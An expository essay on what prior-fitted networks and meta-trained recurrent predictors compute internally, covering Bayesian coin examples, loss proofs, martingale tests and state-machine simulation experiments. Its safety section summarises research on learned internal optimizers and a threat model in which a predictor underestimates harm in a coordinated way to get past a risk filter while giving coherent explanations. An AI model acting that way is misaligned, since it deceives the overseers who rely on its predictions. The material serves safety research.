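# What prior-fitted networks and meta-learned Bayesian predictors compute internally

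## What these networks are, and three accounts of what happens inside them

A prior-fitted network is a neural network that learns to make statistical predictions from synthetic data. Its designers write a program that generates small datasets at random, each from a different underlying process, and train the network to predict held-out values in each one. With enough training, the network can take a dataset it was not trained on and produce, in a single pass, nearly the same prediction as Bayes' rule. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method under the name "prior-data fitted networks", or PFNs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out a slightly older line of work that does much the same for sequences, using networks that read one observation at a time and keep a memory. Neither method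 prescribes how the network should arrive at its answer, so what it computes internally is an open question that experiments can address.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and four tosses give three heads and one tail. How probable is heads on the next toss? The observed frequency is 0.75, but four tosses are little evidence, and many coins with θ closer to one half could produce the same result.

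The prior is the distribution of θ before any toss, which here is uniform. A coin with bias θ produces those four tosses with probability θ³(1 − θ). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by this probability and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, 20θ³(1 − θ). The forecast is the average of θ under the posterior, (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. With a uniform prior, the forecast for any record is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is the frequency of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count. This forecast is called the posterior predictive distribution. It is the probability of the next observation averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability.

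Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this problem. For each of 100,000 training sequences, a program drew a new bias and tossed the coin ten times. Before each toss the network output a probability, and its penalty was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the side that came up. The network never received θ or any formula. But the posterior predictive distribution minimizes this penalty on average, so a network that does well in training must output something close to 0.67 after three heads and a tail.

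Training one network across many sampled tasks in this way is called meta-training. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, so the network adapts to the particular coin only through its activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs. The data it receives at that point are the context, and the case it must predict is the query. For the coin, the context is the four tosses and the query is the fifth. For a table of hospital patients, the context would be the rows with a known diagnosis, and the query would be a row with the diagnosis blank.

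Prior-fitted networks are attractive because they make predictions quickly. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes a standard way to approximate Bayesian prediction, which is to draw many parameter values from the posterior with a long sampling procedure and average their predictions. This procedure must be run again for each new dataset. A prior-fitted network does the long computation once, during training, and can then predict quickly for each new dataset, an approach statisticians call amortized inference. Müller and colleagues tested it on Gaussian processes, a family of distributions over functions for which the exact posterior predictive distribution has a formula if the settings of the process are known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the settings were unknown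 and there was no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than one and between 1,000 and 8,000 times faster than the other.

None of this protects against a bad prior. If the real coins are all fair, the right forecast after three heads and a tail is 0.50, but the network would still predict 0.67, the correct answer under the prior it was trained on.

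### Networks that read sets and networks that read sequences

The PFNs of Müller and colleagues take in the whole context at once, as a set. They use a transformer, a layered network in which each position first gathers a weighted mixture of information from other positions (attention) and then processes the result separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. Müller and colleagues left out the usual position markers, so shuffling the context cannot change the prediction. TabPFN, a later network for data tables, belongs to this family.

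Sequential predictors take observations in order. The classic version is a recurrent network, which carries forward only its state, a vector of numbers that it rewrites after each input. A transformer can also predict sequentially if each position may draw only on earlier ones. A set-based PFN ignores the order of observations by design, but a sequential predictor of coin tosses has to learn that heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads call for the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues also describe a version that learns from reward and chooses actions.

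In both families, the loss depends only on the forecast. Müller and colleagues stress that their method models the posterior predictive distribution without constructing the posterior, and Ortega and colleagues write that meta-trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. That wording allows for quite different internal mechanisms.

### Three ways to reach 0.67

On the first account, explicit updating, the network keeps a running belief and revises it with each piece of evidence. For the coin, it could store just the numbers of heads and tails rather than a whole distribution over θ, because any two records with the same counts lead to the same forecasts. A summary that keeps everything needed for prediction is called a sufficient statistic. After three heads and a tail, the network would hold the pair (3, 1), and a final step, the readout, would turn the pair into 4/6, the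 probability of heads on the next toss. In a set-based PFN the evidence has no order, so updating would have to mean pooling evidence across context positions or refining the belief from layer to layer.

In internal search, the network would generate several candidate biases, score each against the tosses, and use the scores to decide its output. With nine candidates, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each scored by θ³(1 − θ), the best is 0.7, just ahead of 0.8. A network that output the best candidate would forecast 0.70, which is noticeably wrong. If it instead averaged the candidates in proportion to their scores, it would output 0.66, close enough to the correct forecast that few tests would detect the difference. This averaging is Bayes' rule on a coarse grid, so it differs from explicit updating only in procedure. Explicit updating keeps a running set of weights and adjusts them after each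 toss, while search generates candidates and tests them against the record when the network has to make a forecast.

The memorized shortcut needs no inference. Before each of ten tosses, the network has seen between zero and nine earlier ones, which makes 1,023 possible histories. With 100,000 training sequences, a large enough network could store a forecast for each history. Counting heads and tails would reduce these histories to 55 pairs of counts. A shortcut can also store tasks instead of histories. If the training coins all had a bias of either 0.3 or 0.8, in equal numbers, a network could learn those two values and infer which one a coin had. After three heads and a tail it would forecast 0.72, which is correct for the training coins but not for coins in general.

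These accounts describe pure cases, and a trained network may mix them. For example, it could count correctly for the first few tosses and fall back on stored patterns later. Ortega and colleagues point out that the training objective does not force a network to merge all histories that lead to the same forecast. In practice, its memory often keeps distinctions it does not need, and training runs from different random starting points can produce different internal mechanisms.

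### What counts as search, and when to expect it

"Search" is the hardest of these words to define. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that much of the later discussion in AI safety uses. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search. Similarly, a network whose forecasts minimize prediction error need not be minimizing anything when it runs.

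In the coin example, the definition clearly covers a network that searches for the bias with the best score. It fits less well if the network scores a fixed grid of biases and averages over them, since that procedure doesn't search for a high score. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. The looser sense, in which generated candidates and their scores determine the output, is more useful for predictors because it covers both cases.

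They also offer a toy model of when training should produce search. Let P be the total effort that training spends, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. Building a network that can do x bits of its own search on each task costs f(x) of that effort. The rest goes into tuning fixed responses, and has to be spread over N different kinds of task. The effort that bears on any one task is then

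(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the best x increases. Meta-training on endless synthetic tasks looks like a case of very large N, which would seem to favor search.

The model assumes, however, that every task needs a completely different policy. This is false for coins, because one short formula works for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play and search adds nothing. They also expect limits on computing time to make search less likely and memory to make it more likely. A PFN answers in one pass through a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network can carry intermediate results from step to step. By this reasoning, a set-based PFN with an easy prior is about the least likely place to find search, and a recurrent agent in a branching environment is a much more likely one. These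 expectations date from 2019 and rest on reasoning rather than experiments, and Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy.

### Why safety researchers care

The answer matters for a proposal to build very capable AI that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that systems trained to maximize reward will tend to acquire dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" instead, a Bayesian predictor that models the world, including the agents in it, without being an agent itself. Internal search is one way such a system could end up doing goal-directed computation. Searching for a coin bias that fits the data well is harmless, because each candidate is scored only on its fit to the data. Search would become dangerous if the candidates were outputs or plans and were scored on something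 other than accuracy. A predictor of the whole world has to predict people, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that this might lead to the dangerous kind of search, because machinery for reasoning about optimizers can also optimize.

In July 2026 the proposers, now at the nonprofit LawZero, published a formal version of their case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper requires that training never reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. It calls a predictor "dangerous" if it would cause serious harm even behind a filter that blocks answers with a high predicted risk. To get past the filter, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, over many queries or by a very large margin. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous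 predictors at any given level of training loss, before training favors any of them, multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, which the paper argues for without measuring either.

It also addresses the objection from internal search. The paper acknowledges a remaining concern that an optimizer hidden in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It replies that such an optimizer would either show up in explanations that people can audit or have to keep making wrong predictions that training penalizes. This reply concerns the network's outputs, regardless of the mechanism that produces them, and is strongest for harms that require many wrong answers. Experiments on small predictors cannot confirm or refute it, but they can show whether training on prediction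 alone tends to produce search.

### Probes and interventions

When the data resemble the training data, researchers can learn little about a network's mechanism from its forecasts alone. Unfamiliar data help somewhat. If a network trained on ten tosses is given a record of 30 heads and 10 tails, a stored table has no entry for it, while correct counting gives 31/42, or 0.74. But a network that counts may also fail if it was never trained to count that high. To learn more, researchers have to look at the activations.

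A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some quantity, such as the number of heads so far, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on fresh sequences, the activations contain that information in a simple form, but the network may not use it. With coins, success can be nearly meaningless. The number of heads is just the sum of the tosses, so a probe could recover it from a state that merely stored them. A sensible check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. A better one is to probe for something that is hard to compute from the input, such as the full posterior in a sufficiently complex problem. A failed probe proves little, because the network may encode the quantity in a way that no linear model can read.

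Causal interventions test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in it. In ablation, the experimenter removes an activation or replaces it with its average value. In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a probe has found a direction in the network's state that tracks the number of heads. The experimenter runs the network on three heads and a tail, then overwrites only that direction with its value from a run on one head and three tails. A network that keeps separate counts of heads and tails would now hold a count of one for each. If its forecast drops from 0.67 to 0.50, the readout depends on the count of heads. The patch has to be narrow. Overwriting a recurrent network's entire state is uninformative, because the forecast depends on earlier flips only through that state. An ablation can also mislead. It may do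 nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information, or do damage only because it pushes the network into a condition that never occurs in normal operation.

Even a clean patching result does not show how the network computed the count or the posterior. To show that it searches, an experimenter must also find activations that represent distinct candidates and others that represent their scores, then show that raising one candidate's score shifts the forecast in the predicted direction. A claim of memorization also needs its own evidence, such as the network responding differently to histories from its training data than to equivalent new ones.

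## Why training on samples from a prior produces a Bayesian predictor

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and gets heads. By Bayes' rule, the coin is the heads-heavy kind with probability 0.9, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

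A network can learn to output 0.82 without applying Bayes' rule, because the number is already in the training data as a frequency. Suppose there are 1,000 training sequences, 500 from each kind of coin. About 450 of the heads-heavy sequences start with a head, and so do about 50 of the others. The second toss is also a head in about 405 of those 450 and about 5 of those 50. A second head therefore follows in about 410 of the 500 sequences that start with a head, or 82 percent. Coins that fit the evidence better supply more of the matching sequences. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

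### How the loss leads to the posterior predictive

The log loss is smallest when the network outputs exactly this frequency. Let p be the true probability of heads given the context, and q the network's forecast. The expected loss on the next toss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Adding and subtracting the same expression with log p and log(1 − p) in it splits the loss into two parts:

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

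The left-hand bracket is the entropy of the toss, the loss that even a perfect forecaster incurs because the outcome is random. The right-hand bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.82, the entropy is 0.47 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A network that outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, which is 0.22 nats more than the minimum.

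The same split works for any prior that a program can sample from, as Müller and colleagues prove. Averaged over all the contexts D and queries x that the prior generates,

expected loss = average entropy of p(y | x, D) + average KL divergence from p(y | x, D) to q(y | x, D),

where p(y | x, D) is the posterior predictive distribution and q(y | x, D) is the network's output. Training cannot change the entropy. It can only lower the KL term, which reaches zero when the network outputs the posterior predictive for every context. In a sequence the losses at each step add up, and the argument applies to each step separately.

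This also changes what overfitting means. Müller and colleagues generate new datasets throughout training, so the network never sees a fixed set that it could memorize, and any real drop in expected loss brings its output closer to the exact answer. (With a finite stock of training tasks the minimizer is different, and memorizing can pay.)

A network that picks the likelier kind of coin and forecasts as if that choice were certain outputs 0.90 instead of 0.82 after one head, which raises its expected loss by only 0.03 nats. After two heads the right forecast is 0.89, and the mistake adds about 0.0005 nats. Training therefore penalizes a network heavily for ignoring the evidence but only slightly for committing to the best hypothesis, so a network whose loss is close to the minimum could be either averaging over the hypotheses or picking the best one.

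### What has to hold, and where the guarantee stops

The proof describes the minimum of the loss. A real network reaches it only if two conditions hold, which *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) calls realizability and convergence. Realizability means that some setting of the weights makes the network output the posterior predictive, and convergence means that training finds such a setting.

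Realizability can fail for reasons other than network size, such as a lack of memory. On the two-coin problem, a network that can't remember earlier tosses does best by outputting 0.5 every time. Its average excess loss is 0.22 nats on the second toss and climbs toward 0.37 nats on later tosses. This happens even if the network could represent each coin perfectly in isolation, because the right forecast depends on the earlier tosses. Genewein and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds however powerful the memoryless network is.

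The form of the output can also prevent a network from matching the posterior predictive. For a continuous quantity, a network that can output only bell curves cannot match a posterior predictive with two peaks. Müller and colleagues instead divide the range into buckets that are equally probable under the prior, and the network outputs a probability for each bucket. They prove that, with enough buckets, this form of output can approximate any density in a broad class as closely as desired.

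No comparable proof shows that training converges. Training uses gradient descent, which can stall or settle on a poor solution, so the evidence that training works has to come from experiments.

Even when both conditions hold, the result determines only the network's outputs, not how the network computes them, and only for data that the prior can produce. If the bag held only two-headed and two-tailed coins, a record with one head and one tail would have probability zero. Bayes' rule would then give no forecast, and the network's output could be anything.

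The training loss also barely constrains predictions on rare data. With the original coins, about six in a million sequences of twenty tosses contain exactly ten heads. The correct forecast after such a sequence is 0.5. A network that outputs 0.9 is seriously wrong, but the error adds only about three millionths of a nat to the average loss at that step, so training will hardly correct it.

This is the guarantee's main practical weakness for networks used on real data. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) stresses that TabPFN's behavior depends on how well its training prior matches the data. It cites work by the statistician Thomas Nagler showing that a suitable architecture alone does not guarantee consistent answers when the task shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) addresses how to detect when such a shift is harmful.

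### How close trained networks come

The loss decomposition lets experimenters compare how closely methods approximate the exact posterior predictive, even when nobody can compute it. The entropy term is the same for every method, so if one method's average loss is 0.05 nats lower than another's, its KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive is also 0.05 nats lower. Müller and colleagues used this comparison throughout their 2021 experiments.

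On Gaussian processes with known settings, the network's predictions still closely matched the exact answer for datasets with five input features and up to 2,000 examples, in tests on 1,000 datasets of each size. The remaining gap in loss shrank with training on more synthetic datasets.

Müller and colleagues also tested a harder case, the Bayesian neural network, in which the unknown process is itself a small neural network with random weights. No formula gives its posterior predictive, so statisticians either sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) or fit a simpler distribution to it with variational inference. The tests used networks with 5 or 64 hidden units per layer and 100 datasets of 100 labeled examples each. The PFN reached the same loss about 1,000 times faster than the variational method and 10,000 times faster than the MCMC sampler.

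These timings exclude the PFN's own training, which took up to a few days on one GPU for the networks in the paper. The experiment shows how the three methods rank, but not how far the best one is from the exact answer, because the entropy of this prior is unknown.

Müller and colleagues also applied a PFN to 20 small real tables, giving it 30 labeled rows at a time. Its training prior covered many neural network architectures. The PFN's expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.025, compared with 0.066 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. This is good evidence that the prior suited those tables, but it doesn't measure how close the PFN came to the exact posterior predictive, which nobody could calculate for them.

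#### Coins that change partway

Genewein and colleagues chose a hard problem that has an exact solution. A coin of unknown bias produces a stretch of tosses, then a new coin replaces it without any signal, and this repeats until the sequence reaches 256 tosses. To forecast well, a predictor has to weigh many hypotheses about when the coin changed and what the bias was in each stretch.

The changes came from several distributions. In one, there is a change at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half, and the same rule then applies to each half, each quarter, and so on. The exact Bayesian predictor for this distribution is an algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting (PTW). Another distribution allows changes anywhere, and the running time of its exact predictor, LIN, grows with the square of the sequence length.

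Genewein and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs (which have memory cells), each from ten random starting points. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a forecaster that knows the true bias at every toss. The exact Bayesian predictors also have some regret because they have to infer the bias.

On LIN data, every network matched the exact predictor almost perfectly over 10,000 test sequences, regardless of its starting point. On PTW data, the best run of each architecture came close to the optimum, except for the simplest recurrent network, which did slightly worse. Typical runs varied more, so convergence depended partly on chance.

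Tests on data that broke the training assumptions were more informative. When the lengths of the stretches came from a different distribution, the LIN-trained networks did about as well as LIN itself, which was no longer optimal. They had evidently learned the particular assumptions in their training prior, which a merely flexible predictor would not need to share. The PTW-trained networks matched their algorithm less closely. They were slightly more robust to the change than exact PTW, and those that had fitted PTW best were the least robust.

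Performance also fell when Genewein and colleagues tested the networks on sequences longer than 256, up to length 4,096. It fell least for the LSTMs. Part of the decline comes from the prior, because under PTW the likely places for a change depend on the total length of the sequence. A network trained at length 256 has therefore learned a slightly wrong prior for longer sequences, even if it updates correctly.

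#### Random programs

The prior can be widened to include every computer program as a hypothesis. A program that is ℓ bits long has prior weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Bayesian prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal from the 1960s. No computer can carry out the calculation, but it is easy to sample from the prior by running random programs and recording what they print. Meta-training on these samples could therefore, in principle, approximate Solomonoff induction.

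Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. Their networks' proper target was therefore the exact predictor for this truncated prior, which is weaker than Solomonoff's predictor.

The distance to an optimum could be measured only on a simpler kind of data, sequences of bits in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier ones, because an exact predictor exists for these. On 6,000 sequences of length 256, the largest transformer matched the exact predictor and the largest LSTM came close. At length 1,024, the transformers failed and the LSTMs generalized best.

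For the program data, there was only an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, given by the length of the program that produced the sequence after redundant instructions were removed. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though they were not given the programs. But the bound is loose, as Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge, so beating it gives little idea of how close the networks were to the ideal.

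They also took the overlap between the transformer's forecasts and the exact ones as a sign that the transformer implements a Bayesian mixture. The overlap shows that the transformer predicts well, but it is weak evidence about how it computes its predictions.

### Checking for Bayesian behavior without the exact answer

On real data there is usually no exact Bayesian predictor to compare the network with. But Bayesian forecasts must be consistent with one another in certain ways, and a network's forecasts may not be.

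Because coin tosses are exchangeable, a Bayesian predictor must give every reordering of a sequence the same probability. For the two-coin bag, multiplying the exact forecasts gives 0.045 for both head-head-tail and head-tail-head. The network that always uses the likelier coin's probability, and outputs 0.5 when there is a tie, gives 0.045 and 0.025, so it fails this requirement even though its loss was barely above the minimum. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that meets the requirement at every sequence length is equivalent to Bayesian prediction with some prior.

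A set-based PFN's architecture ignores the order of its context, so shuffling the context is not an informative test. Müller and colleagues added positional encodings back to their transformer to measure their effect. The version without them fitted a Gaussian process better, by a margin that grew slowly with the number of examples.

#### The martingale test

A second requirement is that a predictor's forecast should not change, on average, when it is updated on data the predictor generated itself. Suppose the exact predictor has seen one head and forecasts 0.82, then generates the next toss from that forecast. The toss is a head with probability 0.82, which raises the forecast to 0.89, and a tail with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.50. The average forecast is still 0.82. The network that commits to the more likely coin starts at 0.90, but its average forecast falls to 0.86 after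 one generated toss.

This is the martingale property. A network can pass the test and still be a poor predictor. For example, one that always outputs 0.5 passes perfectly, because it behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the test on language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the coin experiment, each model received 50 tosses and continued the sequence. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model over 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on a short continuation. In the coin experiment, GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses, and its uncertainty shrank too slowly as it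 saw more.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long continuations are the weaker part of their case because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. An exact Bayesian predictor for Genewein's changing coins would fail the martingale test. After a long run of heads, it would expect another head next but be much less sure about a toss 100 steps ahead, because the coin may have changed by then. Language models learn from text, where order matters. Their failures show that they do not treat the tosses as exchangeable, which is a defect if the user knows the tosses are exchangeable. But they could still be approximating Bayesian prediction under a prior in which the coin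 can change.

PFNs are a fairer target, because their designers choose a prior under which the rows of a table are exchangeable. *Position* (2025), which argues that the future of Bayesian prediction lies with these networks, reports an initial martingale test on them. As the networks took in their own samples, the average standard deviation of their forecasts fell slightly over the first few steps and then held steady. The paper counts the early fall as a violation, but an exact predictor's individual forecasts also narrow on average as it takes in more data, as in the two-coin example. The fall is a violation only if the averaged forecast narrows too.

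#### Why the property matters for PFNs

A forecast alone does not show how much the network could still learn. Before any toss, the forecast is 0.5 both for a coin from the two-coin bag and for a coin known to be fair. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out that this is why PFNs give no measure of uncertainty about quantities such as an average. One remedy is to have the network generate many long runs of made-up data and see how much the results vary. For the fair coin, the share of heads always ends up near 0.5. For a coin from the bag, it ends up near 0.9 or 0.1, which recovers the two hypotheses. Nagler and Rügamer propose a method of this kind, and *TabMGP* (2025) builds another on TabPFN. Both rely on the network's forecasts being coherent.

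Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested a related kind of coherence across the columns of a table. In one example, a network predicts a wine's quality rating from a table with no column for color. It then predicts the rating with that column included, once for a red wine and once for a white, and the two predictions are averaged, weighted by the network's own probabilities for each color. If the predictions all came from a single joint distribution, this average would equal the direct prediction. Another test checks whether predicting color first and rating second gives the same joint probabilities as the reverse order.

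They ran both tests on six networks, including versions 2 and 3 of TabPFN, and every network failed both on every dataset. The failures were mostly small in classification. For TabPFN version 3, the probabilities that the direct and averaged predictions assigned to the same event differed by at most 0.006 to 0.05 on average, depending on the dataset, though for one wine the difference was 0.66. The order of prediction mattered more for continuous quantities, where the average difference for TabPFN version 2 was between 0.13 and 0.22. More accurate networks were not reliably more consistent.

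These results bear only indirectly on whether the networks are Bayesian. The direct prediction uses a table without the color column, while the averaged one uses a table that includes it, and even an exact Bayesian calculation can give different answers when the evidence differs. Klötergens and colleagues therefore compare the networks with the true distribution of the data, which does not have to be inferred from a table. They prove that the combined KL divergence of the two predictions from that distribution is at least the square of their discrepancy. This bound is 0.44 nats for the wine with the largest discrepancy, but a negligible 0.0004 for a discrepancy of 0.02. They add that the violations do not refute the martingale property, but that anyone who builds a method on such coherence needs to verify it first.

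## Recurrent predictors that track sufficient statistics

A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine, a device that moves from one internal state to the next as inputs arrive. Two fixed functions govern every step:

y_t = f(x_t, s_{t−1}) and s_t = g(x_t, s_{t−1}).

At each step, a recurrent network takes the input x_t and the previous state s_{t−1} and produces the output y_t and the new state s_t. Training determines f and g, the functions that compute the output and new state. Once trained, the network always produces the same sequence of states from the same starting state and inputs, and it can use the past only through its current state.

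The exact Bayesian coin predictor is also a state machine, whose state is the pair of counts (heads, tails). It starts at (0, 0), adds one to the matching count after each toss, and predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(heads + tails + 2). Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both lead to (1, 1), after which the same later tosses produce the same states and predictions. With up to 20 tosses, there are 2,097,151 possible histories but only 231 pairs of counts, and 184,756 of those histories end at (10, 10).

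A very different machine can make identical forecasts. Its state is a single number that starts at 0. After each toss, it adds 2 for a head or 1 for a tail, then divides by 3. One head gives 2/3, a head then a tail gives 5/9, and a tail then a head gives 7/9. No two histories share a number, because its base-3 digits list the tosses, latest first. If the output function counts the 2s and 1s among those digits and applies the usual formula, every forecast is correct. But the state only stores the input, so all the inference happens in the output function.

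Both states are sufficient statistics because each contains everything the forecasts need. Only the pair of counts is minimal, meaning that it keeps no distinctions the forecasts don't need. If a network maps histories that lead to the same forecasts to the same state, it has learned the minimal statistic rather than just recorded the data.

A sufficient state has to support all later forecasts, so it must store more than the next one. The forecast probability of heads is 0.5 after one head and one tail, and also after ten of each. Another head should raise it to 0.60 in the short record but only to 0.52 in the long one. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) proves that a minimal sufficient statistic of this kind can always be updated from its previous value and the next input, without the full history. The paper concludes that training a memory to predict the future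 would produce a state with this property under ideal conditions: sufficient capacity, an infinite prediction horizon and exact optimization.

### The machine that training should build

Ortega and colleagues predicted that meta-training would produce a state machine that tracks sufficient statistics. To forecast well, a recurrent network must retain all past information that helps predict the future, so its memory has to be a sufficient statistic. This does not imply that the statistic is minimal, so the memory may also contain information that is not needed for prediction.

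They illustrated the prediction with the coin network from the opening example, which had 20 LSTM cells. The diagram of the counting machine is a lattice that widens by one state per toss, with neighboring paths rejoining. They plotted the network's memory along its first two principal components, the directions in which it varied most, and the points formed a similar lattice. A network that only stored its input would have produced a tree whose branches never rejoin. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one network compared by eye, and a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions.

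*Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) claims that selective state space models, a newer type of recurrent network whose update rule depends on the current input, can represent optimal filters, and that meta-training drives them toward Bayes-optimal prediction. The theorem is about prediction error, so it leaves open whether the learned state is compact or verbose.

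### Testing whether one machine simulates another

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, replaced the visual comparison with a test from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates each state of N into a state of M so that two conditions hold:

- Transitions: when both machines receive the same inputs, the translated states of N are exactly the states that M passes through.
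- Outputs: for any input, N in state s gives the same output as M in state φ(s).

If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation in different notations.

The counting machine simulates the base-3 machine, because counting digits translates any base-3 state into the right pair of counts. The base-3 machine does not simulate the counting machine, because a function can translate the counts (1, 1) into only one base-3 state, and the base-3 machine is at 5/9 after heads-then-tails but at 7/9 after tails-then-heads. Translating a network's states into counts therefore tests whether the network has kept enough information, and translating in the other direction tests whether it has merged equivalent histories.

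Neural networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues used an approximate version. They trained φ, a small neural network with three hidden layers, to predict one machine's state from the other's on 500 sequences, and tested it on 500 new ones. State dissimilarity is the mean squared error of the translated states. Output dissimilarity is the KL divergence between the forecasts made before and after translation, summed over the sequence.

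They used ten prediction tasks, each with 20 observations per sequence. Three involved coins with different priors over the bias, three involved three-sided dice, two involved waiting times, and two involved numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown mean. In every task, the exact predictor needs only a few numbers. For the bell curve, it keeps an estimate m of the mean and a precision p, which measures how certain that estimate is. An observation x with precision τ changes m to (pm + τx)/(p + τ) and p to p + τ. Starting from m = 0 and p = 1, with τ = 1, observations of 2 and then 4 move the estimate to 1 and then to 2.

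Each task had ten LSTM networks, trained from different starting points. Each network's state had 64 numbers. Layers three units wide would have been enough in principle, but networks that small trained more slowly and less reliably.

#### The results in each direction

The trained networks' forecasts were virtually indistinguishable from the exact predictor's. Translating the networks' states into the exact predictor's states left almost no dissimilarity in either states or forecasts. When the exact predictor's states were translated into network states, the results were usually close to the network's real states, but the network's readout often produced noticeably wrong forecasts from them.

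Mikulik and colleagues believe that the networks' statistics are sufficient but not minimal. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states, and nothing in training penalizes this difference.

The base-3 machine shows how extra distinctions can make the translated forecasts wrong, even when the machine forecasts correctly from every state it reaches by itself. A φ that minimizes squared error translates (1, 1) into 2/3, the average of 5/9 and 7/9. But 2/3 is also the machine's state after a single head, so its readout would forecast 0.67 instead of 0.50.

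The procedure itself is another possible cause. To place a coin record in a 64-number state, Mikulik and colleagues used φ to set the position along the network's two leading principal components, and set all the other components to their average values. According to the paper's appendix, the two leading components explained 94 percent of the variance in the trained network's states for coins with a uniform prior. Across the ten prediction tasks, the share explained ranged from 88 to 97 percent, using two or more components depending on the task. If the forecasts depend on the remaining variance, translation will damage them even in a network that merges every equivalent history. Such a network might arrange the count pairs on a curved surface, which this procedure would flatten.

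The low state dissimilarity makes this alternative more plausible. It suggests that the network's position along the leading components was close to a function of the exact statistic, so the forecasts may have failed because of the components that the procedure averaged away. Non-minimality is still a reasonable explanation, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. A more direct test would be to feed a network many reorderings of the same tosses and compare the spread of the resulting states with the distance between states for different counts.

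The tasks also limit what the result can show about harder problems. In the published NeurIPS meta-review of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), the reviewer accepted that the comparison needs tasks with known solutions, but thought these tasks were "fundamentally different from problems of real significance".

### What an untrained network can match

State dissimilarity was often no higher for untrained networks, so the close match from network states to exact states is weaker evidence than it seems. Mikulik and colleagues discuss this mainly for their reward-based tasks and suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different state, much as the base-3 machine does. The counts can then be recovered in principle, and a flexible φ can learn to do the counting itself.

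The low dimension of the trained states does not prove learning either. In the coin network with a uniform prior, the two leading components explained 98 percent of the variance before training, slightly more than after it.

Output dissimilarity removes part of the problem, because an untrained network forecasts badly. But once φ recovers the counts accurately, the measure only compares the network's forecasts with the exact ones, as the behavioral comparison already did. Success in this direction shows only that the network forecasts well and that its state contains the statistic in some form, so a base-3 machine with a good readout would also pass.

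Storing the data can also work on sequences this short. Mikulik and colleagues trained memoryless networks that received a window of the most recent observations as input. Short windows hurt performance badly, but when the window covered the whole sequence, these networks almost matched the LSTMs on some tasks, including the dice. On other tasks, their performance leveled off well short of the LSTMs'.

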